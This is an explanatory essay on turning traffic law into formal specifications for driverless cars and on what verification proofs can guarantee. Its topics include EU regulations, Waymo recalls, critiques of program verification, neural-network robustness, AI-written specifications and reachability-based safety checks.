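Rules written specifically for driverless vehicles still contain all of these. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, the certification that a vehicle model needs before manufacturers can sell it. It applies to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, it limits combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², but exceeding this limit may be "appropriate", for example in an emergency. It also requires "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances". The ADS must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so every evaluative term in those rules becomes part of the requirements. Regulators also use the standard of a competent and careful driver in approving vehicles, and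 that standard is evaluative too.

Regulators can also leave the convention to the manufacturer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for cars that park themselves. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Many of the collision tests then use this object. On a literal reading, the manufacturer of a car that could not detect toddlers could specify a larger object and pass those tests with it. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and may demand further scenarios, so it could prevent this if it noticed the problem.

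The German highway project handled vague terms by writing each rule in two versions, one met only when a driver has clearly obeyed the rule and one met only when a driver has clearly broken it. For following distance at 100 km/h, an illustrative pair would be "at least 50 metres" and "less than 25 metres". A driver at 35 metres meets neither condition, so the software gives no verdict. Meeting the first version is sufficient for compliance, and avoiding the second is necessary. Such conditions can still be written when no formula matches a principle exactly. A carmaker should design to the stricter version, and a prosecutor should rely on the more lenient one. The method works less well for "mutual consideration", because people can list clear violations, such as deliberately splashing a pedestrian, but can hardly write a condition that guarantees a driver has been considerate.

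### Exceptions the statute does or does not contain

Traffic law also has many exceptions. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, which used defeasible deontic logic. In this logic, a rule with higher priority can override the conclusion of another, so it can determine whether a driver has permission to overtake even when two rules conflict.

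This works when the exception is in the text. British law lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A formaliser can add that exception as a defeater with a numerical speed limit. Where the law contains no such exception, people may still expect one. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video of a car behind a cyclist moving at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited crossing, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about strict compliance with the law.

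The sample was small, and its 12 academics and 6 people from industry had no special authority to relax a traffic rule. Still, their answers show that designers must choose between specifying what the statute says and what sensible drivers do. Under the statute, the car follows the cyclist for as long as the lines continue. Copying sensible drivers means writing an illegal act into the software of every car sold. An explicit exception in the law, like the British one, would remove the dilemma.

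### Translation by language models

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, cites several examples, including TR2MTL, which translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with time limits such as ◇≤*t*. Another retrieves relevant regulations and has a language model reason about them to make driving decisions. A lawyer can read a translated formula before anyone uses it, and a model checker can check a car's design against it. If a language model interprets the law during the journey, a proof has no fixed specification to refer to.

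A translated formula can be grammatical and still wrong. Suppose a model translates the duty to return to the right lane as □(room-to-return → ◇ in-right-lane). This differs from the earlier version only in lacking a time limit, so a score based on matching symbols would rate it highly. But a driver who stayed in the left lane for an hour would not yet have violated it, and no finite recording of a journey could show a violation. A model can also easily omit an exception or reverse an implication, so that "a car that turns must signal" becomes "a car that signals must turn". Accuracy figures for translation therefore mean little unless they measure whether the formula has the right meaning.

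*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* treats this as an unresolved problem and proposes combining model checking with equivalence verification. To check whether two formulas are equivalent, a program searches for a history that satisfies one and violates the other. An hour in the left lane would be such a history for the two versions of the overtaking duty. This is a good way to expose disagreements between two translators, human or machine, but if both misread the statute in the same way, the formulas are equivalent and the program finds nothing. It seems wise to have a person read each translation too, as stakeholders did with the connections a language model suggested for SLEEC rules.

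### A ban on weighting people

Part of one ethical rule in the EU regulation is easier to formalise than "sufficient distance". If a risk to human life is unavoidable and the only alternatives endanger different people, the ADS "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The 2026 amendment left this clause unchanged.

The clause resembles a property from computer security called non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. In security, it means that secret data have no effect on what an outsider can observe. For the car, let *c* be the personal characteristics of the people at risk and *x* everything else about the situation. The property is:

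action(*x*, *c*) = action(*x*, *c*′) for every *c* and *c*′, and every *x* in which the risk is unavoidable

Changing only the personal characteristics *c* must not change what the car does. A single journey cannot show a violation, because detecting one requires comparing two situations. A checker can run two copies of the software with different values of *c* and look for any difference in their actions.

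The regulation's clause on weighting is easier to formalise than its duty to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life", because the clause restricts what a decision may depend on rather than what happens as a result. Checking the clause does not require anyone to decide how much a life is worth or what the best action is. The result also holds whatever pedestrians do, since it concerns only how the software uses its information. To check the duty, someone must decide how much protection is enough. A car that never exceeded 5 km/h would protect more lives than one driving at 50, but the regulation also expects the ADS to avoid disrupting traffic. Not all prohibitions are as easy to formalise as the clause on weighting, and the German ban on endangering other drivers is one that is not.

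The regulation does not list the personal characteristics that the ADS must ignore, so the designer has to choose them. The designer could start with age, gender and physical or mental constitution, which a German ethics commission named in 2017. The designer must also interpret "vulnerability", because the regulation states that the ADS should take the vulnerability of road users into account. If the word means being a pedestrian or cyclist instead of a car occupant, the two provisions are compatible. If it includes the frailty of an 80-year-old, they conflict, because the ADS must both consider age and ignore it.

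Changing *c* while keeping *x* fixed is also difficult. A child is shorter than an adult and may move less predictably, so a car that predicts movement from age might classify a collision as unavoidable with a child but avoidable with an adult, or the reverse. The formula would then apply to only one of the two situations. To prevent this, the specification would have to define an unavoidable risk by physical facts alone, such as positions, speeds and braking capacity.

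Non-interference may be stricter than the clause. A car with the detector that often missed children in simulator tests would violate non-interference because it would act differently according to age, even if its designers had never assigned anyone a weight. A lawyer could argue that such a car does not "provide for" any weighting. But the effect on a person in the road is much the same, so the stricter reading seems the better one to verify.

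A designer can simplify the proof by giving the planning software only each person's position, speed and type of road user. The software then cannot use age directly, although the faulty detector could still leave some children out of the data the planner receives. Non-interference is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable behaviour, because a car that never braked for anyone would also satisfy it.

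### Orders given by hand

People on the road create some traffic rules on the spot. A police officer can wave cars through a red light, for example, and the German regulations expressly give officers' directions priority over other rules. The EU regulation requires an ADS to interact safely with police officers, road workers and emergency personnel.

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the US regulator NHTSA over such orders. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that one came after a collision at an intersection. The car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. The other recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. According to the recall documents described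 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. An earlier recall over construction zones, which NHTSA (2026) dates to June, covered 3,871 vehicles.

The hand-signal fault, in which a car failed to stay stopped, shows how much can depend on one temporal operator. An engineer might first write:

□(sees-stop-signal → stationary)

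When a lorry passes between the car and the officer, the car no longer sees a stop signal, so this rule no longer keeps it stationary. In most drivers' understanding, the order lasts until the officer withdraws it. Temporal logic can express this with the operator W, where *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does:

□(stopped-by-officer → (stationary W released))

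This version keeps the car in place while the lorry passes. But if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves without waving anyone on, the car stays there forever. The engineer needs another defeater for when the officer has left, and the car must be able to tell an officer who has left from one who is hidden. Hogan also points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the person directing traffic may not be a police officer. A driver might sensibly obey a passer-by who is stopping cars before a crash site, but ignore the same passer-by waving them through a red light.

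The rule "never drive in a closed lane" is simple to write. The main difficulty is identifying closed lanes, since cones, signs or a parked lorry can close a lane that is open on the car's map. For the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes: failing to recognise the construction zone, and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is a mistake about the facts and the second is a mistake in ranking priorities, as in the school-bus recall. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

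A California police manoeuvre called a rolling roadblock is harder to put into a formula. Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody passes and a gap opens in the traffic ahead. The police may need the gap to clear debris or deal with an accident. A Waymo car tried to overtake such a roadblock, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. No sign gave a speed limit or closed a lane. Hogan had not known of the practice before moving to California, but used common sense, slowed down and stayed behind the police. Engineers can now add the rule "do not pass a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on". A general rule to obey the police is just as easy to write, but it is useful only if the car can work out what the police want.

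California's motor vehicle regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November. Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country while it worked on a fix for how they handle closed lanes. The cars now satisfy every rule about closed freeway lanes because they don't drive on freeways.

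## What a proof about software says about the physical world

Once engineers have written a traffic rule as a formula such as □(follows → gap ≥ *d*), they can try to prove that a car's software obeys it. In the program, however, "gap" is a number in memory, not the physical distance that the law regulates. Computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about how much this difference matters.

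### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that proving the software correct would not have prevented the alarm. Programmers base both a program and its specification on a model, a simplified description of the world that leaves some features out. The designers had not allowed for radar echoes from the moon, so the software could have met its specification and still reported an attack.

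Cantwell Smith also gives the example of a programmer who wants to factor numbers. The programmer writes the specification "given *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*", proves that the program meets it, and types in 14. The program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14. Cantwell Smith concludes that a proof establishes only the "relative consistency" of two formal descriptions, the program and the specification. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but he knew of no such theory for how models relate to the world.

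An earlier attack, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), was mainly about how people come to trust proofs. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, reuse it and find its mistakes. Even so, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. Nobody would read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program, and the paper predicted that for real programs an automatic verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

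They added two logical objections. Requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to take an informal step between them. Comparing a program with a specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently, but in practice programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other.

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer set aside the social argument. Deduction can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is an abstract structure, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer held that no deduction can guarantee what a physical object will do.

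### The reply from engineering

Fetzer's argument applies equally to bridges. An engineer who calculates the load on a beam proves something about a mathematical beam, and the calculation is still useful. The logician Jon Barwise gave this reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Barwise treats program verification as applied mathematics. The theorem holds for a model, and people rely on it for the machine because they have evidence that the model fits. The evidence is better than usual for computers, since people designed them and understand them fairly well. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that Newton's laws are accurate enough to land a man on the moon, although they fail for electrons and black holes. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that proof makes testing unnecessary.

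Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019), a message to an engineers' mailing list, offers a short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program satisfies it, so verification is possible. This answers the claim, but the proof gives no reason to trust the program.

Fetzer was therefore right that a proof never gives certainty about a physical machine, but the same is true of every calculation in engineering. The prediction about "VERIFIED" turned out false. *seL4* reports a machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, written in 8,700 lines of C. Nobody has to read such a proof line by line, because a program checks every step. People still have to read the specification, and both logical objections from 1979 stand. Cantwell Smith's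 argument has held up best, because it applies to a machine's surroundings as well as to the machine. Barwise agreed with him on this point, and thought modelling a computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and their environment.

### Where verified programs go wrong

If these replies are right, verified software should fail mostly where its proof relies on assumptions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such failures in three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs.

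| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that the network never lost or repeated a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |

In the first example, the server used a network protocol that sometimes repeats messages. An old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply to a message but not the message itself. The proof was valid, but its assumption about the network was false. Thirteen of the 16 bugs were in specifications or in code that had to satisfy an assumption about its environment, and the faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long.

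More than eight months of searching turned up no bug in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems have many. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to give precise proportions, but a later test had a similar result. In April 2026 a programmer tried to crash lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the theorem prover Lean. As kirancodes reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 105 million automated attempts produced no memory error in the verified code. They did expose a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

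The verifiers of seL4 state that their proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct. According to Paulson, the developers still test the unverified configurations and the timing, and they also test verified functions to confirm that the functions do what people intended.

Proofs with such limits can still protect a physical vehicle. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a 2017 flight by an autonomous helicopter whose computer ran seL4. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick took over some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safety. The relevant property, that one program cannot interfere with another, is entirely about the computer and does not depend on recognising anything outside the helicopter.

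### Ten feet from a pedestrian

A driverless car does depend on that. Leahy and colleagues, a working group of the engineering association IEEE, illustrate one of their grand challenges for verification with their rule about stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian. To follow the rule, the car has to perceive a pedestrian, decide what to do and act, and engineers describe each stage in different terms.

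Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h towards somebody standing in the road, and the brakes take hold half a second after the person comes within range. The stages might have these specifications, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | Works with | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | pixel values, laser echoes | List every pedestrian in the path within 20 m, at a distance correct to 0.5 m |
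| Decision | the list | If the list has a pedestrian in the path at 13.6 m or less, command full braking until the car is at rest |
| Execution | brake pressure, wheel speed | Under full braking, lose at least 6 m/s of speed every second |

A person listed at 13.6 metres may really be at 13.1. The car covers 4.2 metres before the brakes take hold and 5.8 metres while braking, so it stops 3.1 metres from the person, just over ten feet. If worn brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s², it stops about two metres away, even though the software has met its specification. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) recommends writing such specifications as contracts, which state what a component may assume and what it must then deliver. A theorem prover can check the decision stage and show that the three contracts together imply the ten-foot rule. Track tests can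 support the contract for the brakes.

The contract for perception is the weakest, because nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. A colour image from a one-megapixel camera is a list of three million numbers, and the same woman produces very different lists at noon, at dusk and under an umbrella. The numbers may not even contain the answer, however long the formula is. A life-size photograph of a man on the side of a van can produce the same image as a man standing in front of the van, and a formula that gives one result per image must be wrong in one of the two cases. Laser range-finding can distinguish the man from the photograph, but not from a well-made mannequin. The word "pedestrian" also has no precise boundary, so people would have to decide whether it covers a child on a scooter or a mechanic lying under a car.

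Developers therefore define the word by example. People label images, and a neural network (a program with millions of adjustable numbers) learns to reproduce the labels. The labelled images are the closest thing to a specification, but they do not determine the correct label for a new image.

A specification could avoid the word by referring to anything taller than 20 centimetres, but a car that had to stop ten feet from every such object could never drive past a parked van. Alternatively, Fremont and colleagues suggest starting the proof from the positions of objects instead of pixels, which makes the street simple enough to model. The proof then has to assume that the list of objects is correct.

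The IEEE group's other challenges include specifying "reasonable" behaviour, verifying software that makes its own plans, and presenting results so that regulators, users and bystanders can understand them. The group also wants machines to detect when their model of the world no longer fits. This is harder than detecting a known hazard such as fog, because designers cannot model what they have not thought of. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between model and world the "reality gap" and recommends confining neural networks to tasks such as vision, with an architecture that stops their mistakes from spreading. Containing a vision mistake would be difficult in the ten-foot example, because the planner has no other way to detect a person.

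### What a proof about a neural network covers

Researchers can still prove some things about a detector. Luckcuck describes a key property as whether the network could classify two inputs differently although they look identical to a person. To make this exact, a verifier takes one image *x*₀ and a small number ε and tries to prove that the network *f* gives the same answer for every image close to it:

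*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than ε

This property is local robustness, and one way to prove it is to calculate ranges. Suppose a toy detector reads two pixel values, *a* and *b*, and reports a pedestrian when 2*a* − 3*b* is positive. For *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, the score is 0.6. If each value can shift by 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.55 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.35, so the detector still reports the pedestrian after any such change. If each can shift by 0.15, the lowest score is −0.15, and the property fails. In a real network, the verifier calculates ranges like these layer by layer. The ranges become less precise at each layer, so the verifier often has to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

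By 2026 guarantees of this kind had reached networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, though only for very small changes to the image. Since 2022 the annual competition for neural-network verifiers has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. A statistical method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it with networks totalling more than 800 million parameters. For 71% of test images from a standard collection, they guaranteed with high confidence that the answer was right and would stay right under any change up to a fixed size. The largest change allowed, if spread evenly over the image, was about a third of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

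Robustness is also different from accuracy. If a detector misses the child in *x*₀, a proof of robustness shows that it misses the child in every nearly identical image. A camera on the street will also not often produce an image within ε of one that somebody has checked, because a child who moves slightly to one side changes many pixel values by far more than ε. Fremont and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. Faster verifiers would ease the scaling problem, but they would still need a property to prove, and nobody has a formal statement of "detects every pedestrian".

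### When AI writes the proof

For software with a formal specification, proofs have become much easier to produce. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of those in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verification in Dafny, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, set AI agents the harder task of writing whole software projects with many connected files and proving them correct. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects.

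As a result, more of the risk now lies in the specification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications for 581 programming problems described in English, then tested the specifications against correct and incorrect answers. The best model got 77.8% right, and other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%, often failing on problems they could write programs to solve. For example, suppose a program must find the first place where 20 occurs in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. If the specification requires only *a* place containing 20, a program that returns the last one passes with a valid proof.

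*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a similar case, a function that should turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B". An AI-written specification required only that the result be some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" would have satisfied it. The verifier accepted this specification for the real function. It also accepted an empty one that required only "true", the same device Ladkin used against Fetzer.

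The 1979 warning about independence has become relevant again. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by giving them faulty programs along with the English requirements. Some models wrote specifications that described the fault as intended behavior, and the verifier approved the faulty program. In two sets of tests, one model wrote 17 and 21 specifications that reproduced faults from the code in this way, and 12 and 13 that were only too weak. An engineer who asks the same AI system for the software, the specification and the proof therefore has less evidence that the software is correct than the three documents appear to provide.

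Researchers are developing checks for this. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare the translation with that requirement. This should expose a missing "first", but a faithful translation may not reveal a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mathematical statement that passed such a comparison even though its assumptions could not all be true together, which meant that anything could be proved from them. The test for this was to replace the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and see whether the proof still worked. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and found errors that human reviewers had missed.

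Proof checkers also have faults. Lean (2026) fixed a bug in July that could have let a malicious program prove anything. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a different one. Lean's definition of a text-cutting function disagreed with its compiled code, and the company used this contradiction to derive the theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed both bugs quickly, and according to the newsletter Computer Things, such bugs are far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. But checkers matter more as proofs grow. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, so people have to rely on the checker. They can at least read the theorem, which fits on one line, unlike the specification of a driverless car.

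Companies may also weaken a specification on purpose. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that when a proof fails shortly before a release, a team can change the specification until the proof succeeds, and the change will look like engineering judgement. If a car could not stop ten feet from a pedestrian, its maker could change the required distance to six feet. The article recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code. Writing a specification is still useful in itself because it forces people to state what they are relying on. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports finding no new memory-safety flaws in that widely used code, but it does report missing safety warnings and documentation that misdescribed what functions do.

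### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to give advanced AI systems guarantees about their effects on the world, and not only about their code. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
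- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty. For a driverless car, the world model would contain the environment assumptions about brakes, sensors and people, and AI would help write the model.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees. A proof that a new DNA sequence will never harm anyone, for example, would need a model of the human body that biologists do not have. Even with complete rules, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also thought a proof about a physical device is of little use unless somebody keeps inspecting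 it, because its owner may have altered it. He doubted that AI would help with the modelling soon enough to matter.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to its critics in 2025 that the guarantees are relative to a world model, which need not describe everything because developers can begin with limited applications and express uncertain quantities as ranges. This is Barwise's defence of program verification on a larger scale, and it works best when the specification avoids the difficult science. For example, a laboratory can require a DNA synthesiser to make only sequences on an approved list. Software verifiers can prove that the control program enforces the list, but biologists still have to justify each entry, and inspectors have to confirm that nobody has bypassed the program.

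Dickson's doubt about AI is partly out of date, since AI now writes proofs that no team of people would attempt. The results on specifications are less reassuring, and they come from programming problems with known answers, which are easier to test than a model of a street. The proposal also still needs a link between "pedestrian" and the pixels.

Leaving quantities as ranges also makes a system more cautious. If a world model allows for braking anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s², the car has to plan for 5 and drive more slowly than it usually needs to. The effect is small for brakes but can be very large for people. A pedestrian who is standing still may step into the road or stay on the kerb, and a model that allows for both may leave the car with very few safe options.

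## Guarantees against people, animals and vehicles that may do anything

A verifier can treat a car's encounter with a pedestrian on the kerb as a game. On one side, the machine follows a policy, meaning a rule that picks its next action from what it has detected so far. On the other side, the uncontrolled actors make any moves they like within stated limits. The machine wins if no bad outcome, such as a collision, ever happens. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that some policy always wins:

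∃π ∀*w*: the run of π against *w* never reaches a bad state

Here π is a policy, *w* is one complete behaviour of everybody else, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The order of ∃ and ∀ matters. Suppose a person in the road will jump left or right, too late for the car to react. For each jump there is a swerve that avoids the person, so a car that knew the future could always avoid them. A real car has to choose its swerve before the jump, and no single swerve avoids the person in both cases.

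The game covers sensible, careless, drunk and hostile pedestrians, so nobody has to assume that a pedestrian is hostile or predict which kind is on the kerb.

### Collisions that no policy prevents

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) point out in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* that no controller can guarantee safety if obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving car. Assuming a maximum speed for obstacles rules out sudden appearances in the open, but someone can still drive into a stationary car. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the car is never in a collision without also assuming that other people avoid the car.

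Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved weaker properties for a wheeled robot. Their obstacles may change speed and direction instantly, and the only limit on them is a top speed *V*. One of the properties is passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision occurs. If *s* is the robot's speed, the formula is:

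□(*s* ≠ 0 → distance to every obstacle > 0)

Suppose the robot holds its speed for a reaction time ε and then brakes at a rate *b*. It may drive on only if the nearest obstacle is further away than:

*s*²/2*b* + ε*s* + *V*(ε + *s*/*b*)

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the obstacle can travel towards it in the meantime. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², slightly better than in the first example, a car on the parked-car street stops from 50 km/h in 19 metres and 2.2 seconds. A pedestrian with a top speed of 2 metres per second adds 4.5 metres to the required distance, and a cyclist at 6 metres per second adds 13. Mitsch and colleagues also derived monitoring software that starts an emergency stop if an obstacle exceeds *V*, but by then the obstacle may be too close.

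A passively safe robot can still stop somewhere dangerous, such as across the path of a lorry. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the other party enough room to stop. This adds *V*²/2*b*ₒ + τ*V* to the required distance, where *b*ₒ is the other party's weakest braking and τ its longest reaction time. If the cyclist brakes at 3 m/s² after one second, the extra distance is 12 metres. The proof shows that every run of the robot leaves this much room, and that at least one run of the obstacle from there ends without a collision. Mitsch and colleagues consider the cyclist to blame for a collision if the cyclist does not brake.

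Passive safety is also sometimes too strict, because it can make a robot stop for something approaching from behind when driving away would be safer. For roads with lanes, the researchers propose passive orientation safety. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, but it is not responsible for an obstacle that was invisible when it last chose its path. This is much too weak for the parked-car street, because a child behind a van counts as invisible and the theorem remains true even if the car hits the child.

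### States with no way out

A car travelling at 50 km/h ten metres from a wall cannot avoid hitting it if there is no room to steer. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a state from which every available trajectory ends in a collision. A safe policy has to avoid these states as well as collisions.

Verifiers often work with a controlled invariant set instead. From every state in such a set, the car has at least one action that keeps it in the set whatever people, animals and other vehicles do. A car that starts inside and always takes such an action never leaves the set.

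For a stationary obstacle and a car that can brake without delay, one such set is the states in which the gap is greater than *s*²/2*b*. A car doing 10 metres per second with *b* = 8 needs 6.25 metres to stop, so a gap of 7 metres puts it in the set. After half a second of braking, it has travelled 4 metres and slowed to 6 metres per second. The gap is now 3 metres and the car needs 2.25 metres to stop. The margin is still 75 centimetres, because full braking always shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount.

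In a proof, a condition like this serves as a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each cycle of the software preserves. The theorem prover then has to check only one cycle to cover journeys of any length.

### Checking each plan during the journey

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff verify each plan while the car is driving, because a city has too many possible traffic scenes to verify them all beforehand. The basic tool is the reachable set, which contains every state that something can reach from its present one. For a pedestrian with a top speed of 2 metres per second, the reachable positions form a disc with a radius of 2 metres after one second and 4 metres after two. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) count a plan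 as safe if the area the car may occupy never overlaps the area that anyone else may occupy at the same moment. They tested this in drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, add an escape route to every plan. Their software repeats five steps throughout the journey:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
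2. The software calculates everywhere that each of them could be at each moment, within physical limits and traffic law.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still avoid all these areas.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the previous plan, including its fail-safe ending.

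The proof is by induction. The car starts at rest, which counts as safe. If it follows a verified plan in one cycle, in the next it either has a new verified plan or keeps the old one. The old plan is still safe because step 2 already allowed for whatever the others have done since.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. Pek and Althoff tested that by giving a BMW a planner that chose random speeds and weaved about without reacting to obstacles. When they put a foam car in its lane, the BMW stopped just in front of it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports that the vehicle executed only safe trajectories in recorded urban scenarios, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to driving decisions made by a language model.

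One of the BMW's 127 test drives involved a jaywalking pedestrian. The researchers placed a foam figure near the edge of the lane and simulated its movement into the road at 1.5 metres per second. The car, doing 44 km/h, swerved into the next lane and then stopped. The researchers timed the pedestrian's entry for the last moment at which the car could still escape. The test therefore shows that the car can find and carry out an escape when one exists, but not that one always exists. The prediction also assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, and a running child is faster.

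Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human between a suburb and Munich, then ran the checks on the recordings to find out how often the method would interfere with normal driving. In the drive with the most interventions, 98.36% of 6,157 checks succeeded. Of the 101 failures, they judged 47 to be justified, most often because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, mainly because the software did not know the right-of-way rules. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds.

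This low rate depends partly on the reference to traffic law in step 2. In 2018 Markus Koschi and colleagues published a prediction method that uses traffic rules to shrink pedestrians' reachable sets, and drops a rule for any pedestrian seen breaking it. Dropping the rule helps with someone already jaywalking, but may come too late for someone who has just stepped off the kerb. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call their guarantee "legal safety" because it covers all lawful behaviour by other people, rather than all possible behaviour.

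### How fast to pass a row of parked cars

The stopping-distance formula also gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within *d* metres, which is 4(√(1 + *d*) − 1) metres per second with the same delay and braking.

| Closest distance at which someone may step out | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 19 m | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h |
| 5 m | 21 km/h |
| 1 m | 6 km/h |

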